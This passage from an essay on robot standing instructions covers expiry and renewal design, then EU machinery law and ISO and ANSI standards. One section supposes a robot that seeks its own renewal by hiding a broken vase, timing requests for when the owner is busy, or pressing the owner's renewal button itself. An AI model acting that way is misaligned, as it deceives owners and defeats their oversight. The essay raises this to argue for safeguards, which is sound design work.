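Weekly renewal keeps a person in charge, because the owner has to decide each week whether the instruction is still worth having. An owner who has moved out or lost interest will let it lapse. The owner can make a better decision if the renewal screen lists the week's runs, the changes that residents reversed, and any scheduled jobs that the planner created, since those jobs could otherwise continue after the instruction expires.

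Automatic renewal cancels the effect of an expiry date. If the software renews the instruction every seven days unless the owner objects, r again comes only when the owner acts, so the instruction is still a standing one. Some arrangements fall in between, such as renewing only if someone in the house has spoken to the robot that week, which at least shows that people still live there.

A robot that values runs after the expiry date might act to secure its renewal. Suppose it scores each later run at 1 point, with the same discount factor of 0.9. During the last run of the week, renewal is worth about 9 points to it. Giving up 2 points is then worthwhile if doing so raises the chance of renewal by more than 22 percentage points, and giving up 0.1 points is worthwhile if it raises the chance by just over 1 percentage point. A day earlier, renewal is worth only about 0.7 points, so giving up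 0.1 points would have to raise the chance by about 14 percentage points. We would expect such a robot to make most of its effort to secure renewal shortly before the deadline.

Much of that effort could be harmless, like tidying especially well on Sunday. But the robot could also hide a broken vase until Monday, or ask for renewal when the owner is too busy to look at the list. If the planner has access to the owner's phone, it could press the button itself.

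Agent programmers have already written rules that resemble both halves of this choice. In *Maintenance Commitments and Goals*, Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2014) consider an agent that has a maintenance goal and offers another agent something in return for help with it. If the offer expires or ends, the agent can make a new one under a rule called "negotiate" or drop the goal under a rule called "abandon end goal". Both rules apply in the same circumstances, so whether the agent persists depends on which one it uses. Their agent asks for help and the robot would ask for permission to continue, but the designer has the same decision to make. For a home robot, "abandon end goal" is the better default.

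Engineers can also keep the robot out of the renewal process. A separate program can send the owner a fixed message at a fixed time, and the robot's planner needs no access to the owner's answer or even to the date. The robot can still influence the owner through its work, but owners are supposed to judge it by its work. This precaution is easy to add, and I think it matters more than the exact length of the term.

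### What the law and the standards require

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will replace a 2006 directive as the main European rules for machines on 20 January 2027. It exempts household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. Warehouse robots are not exempt. The exemption very likely covers robot vacuums, but it is less clear whether a humanoid that tidies living rooms counts as a household appliance.

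A machine must have a control that brings it safely to a complete stop, and this control must take priority over the ones that start it. Most machines must also have an emergency stop that works at all times. Releasing the emergency stop must not restart the machine, only permit a restart. However, a machine in automatic mode may start, or restart after a stoppage, without anyone's intervention if this creates no hazard. The check at 11:00 therefore seems legal, even after a person has used the ordinary stop control at 10:35.

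If a machine operates with varying levels of autonomy and its behaviour evolves, its control system must not cause it to act beyond its "defined task and movement space". People must also be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The first requirement limits what a robot does and where, but not how long it continues, because "watch aisle 4" can be a defined task just as "scan aisle 4 for spills" can.

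Autonomous mobile machines must also have a supervisory function where relevant. It sends information and alerts to a human supervisor, who doesn't have to watch continuously, and the machine must not be able to operate when the function is inactive. The supervisor may use it only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. These actions don't include cancelling a standing instruction, so a supervisor who stops the robot may need another program to keep it stopped.

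The closest rule to an expiry date applies to remote-controlled machines, which must stop automatically if they detect no validation signal "within a specified time". This works like "stop unless I renew", but the term is much shorter and a device can send the signal without anyone making a decision, so the rule protects against a lost connection more than a forgotten instruction.

Duration does matter elsewhere in the regulation. When the European Commission decides which categories of machine need stricter assessment, it has to consider how often and for how long people are exposed to a hazard. A robot that moves around a home all day exposes people for longer than one that works for an hour a week. But the all-day robot exposes them just as much whether it follows a single standing instruction or 24 separate commands a day.

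The relevant standard for home robots, ISO 13482 from the International Organization for Standardization, has no section on how long an instruction may last, either in its 2014 edition or in the 2024 draft of its replacement. The 2014 edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices*, was still current in mid-2026. It covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots, but excludes industrial ones, and has sections on stopping, restarting, limits to the robot's operating space and incorrect autonomous decisions. The replacement, ISO's *Robotics*, was awaiting formal approval and also covers commercial service robots. Its 2024 draft adds interlocks on starting and restarting, and an annex linking the standard to the Machinery Regulation, which suggests that the drafters expect the regulation to apply to at least some service robots.

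Warehouses in the United States have a newer standard, ANSI/A3 R15.08-3. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports that it sets out the responsibilities of companies that use industrial mobile robots in daily operations. Those companies would decide who renews an instruction such as "watch aisle 4".

These European requirements ensure that someone can stop the machine, but they let the owner or manufacturer decide whether a forgotten instruction ever stops by itself. That could change by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 requires the Commission to build the EU's requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation by then. Those requirements include human monitoring, so a rule that a person must periodically renew a robot's standing instructions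 would fit among them. The rule would exempt prohibitions and require a warning whenever a monitoring job lapses.
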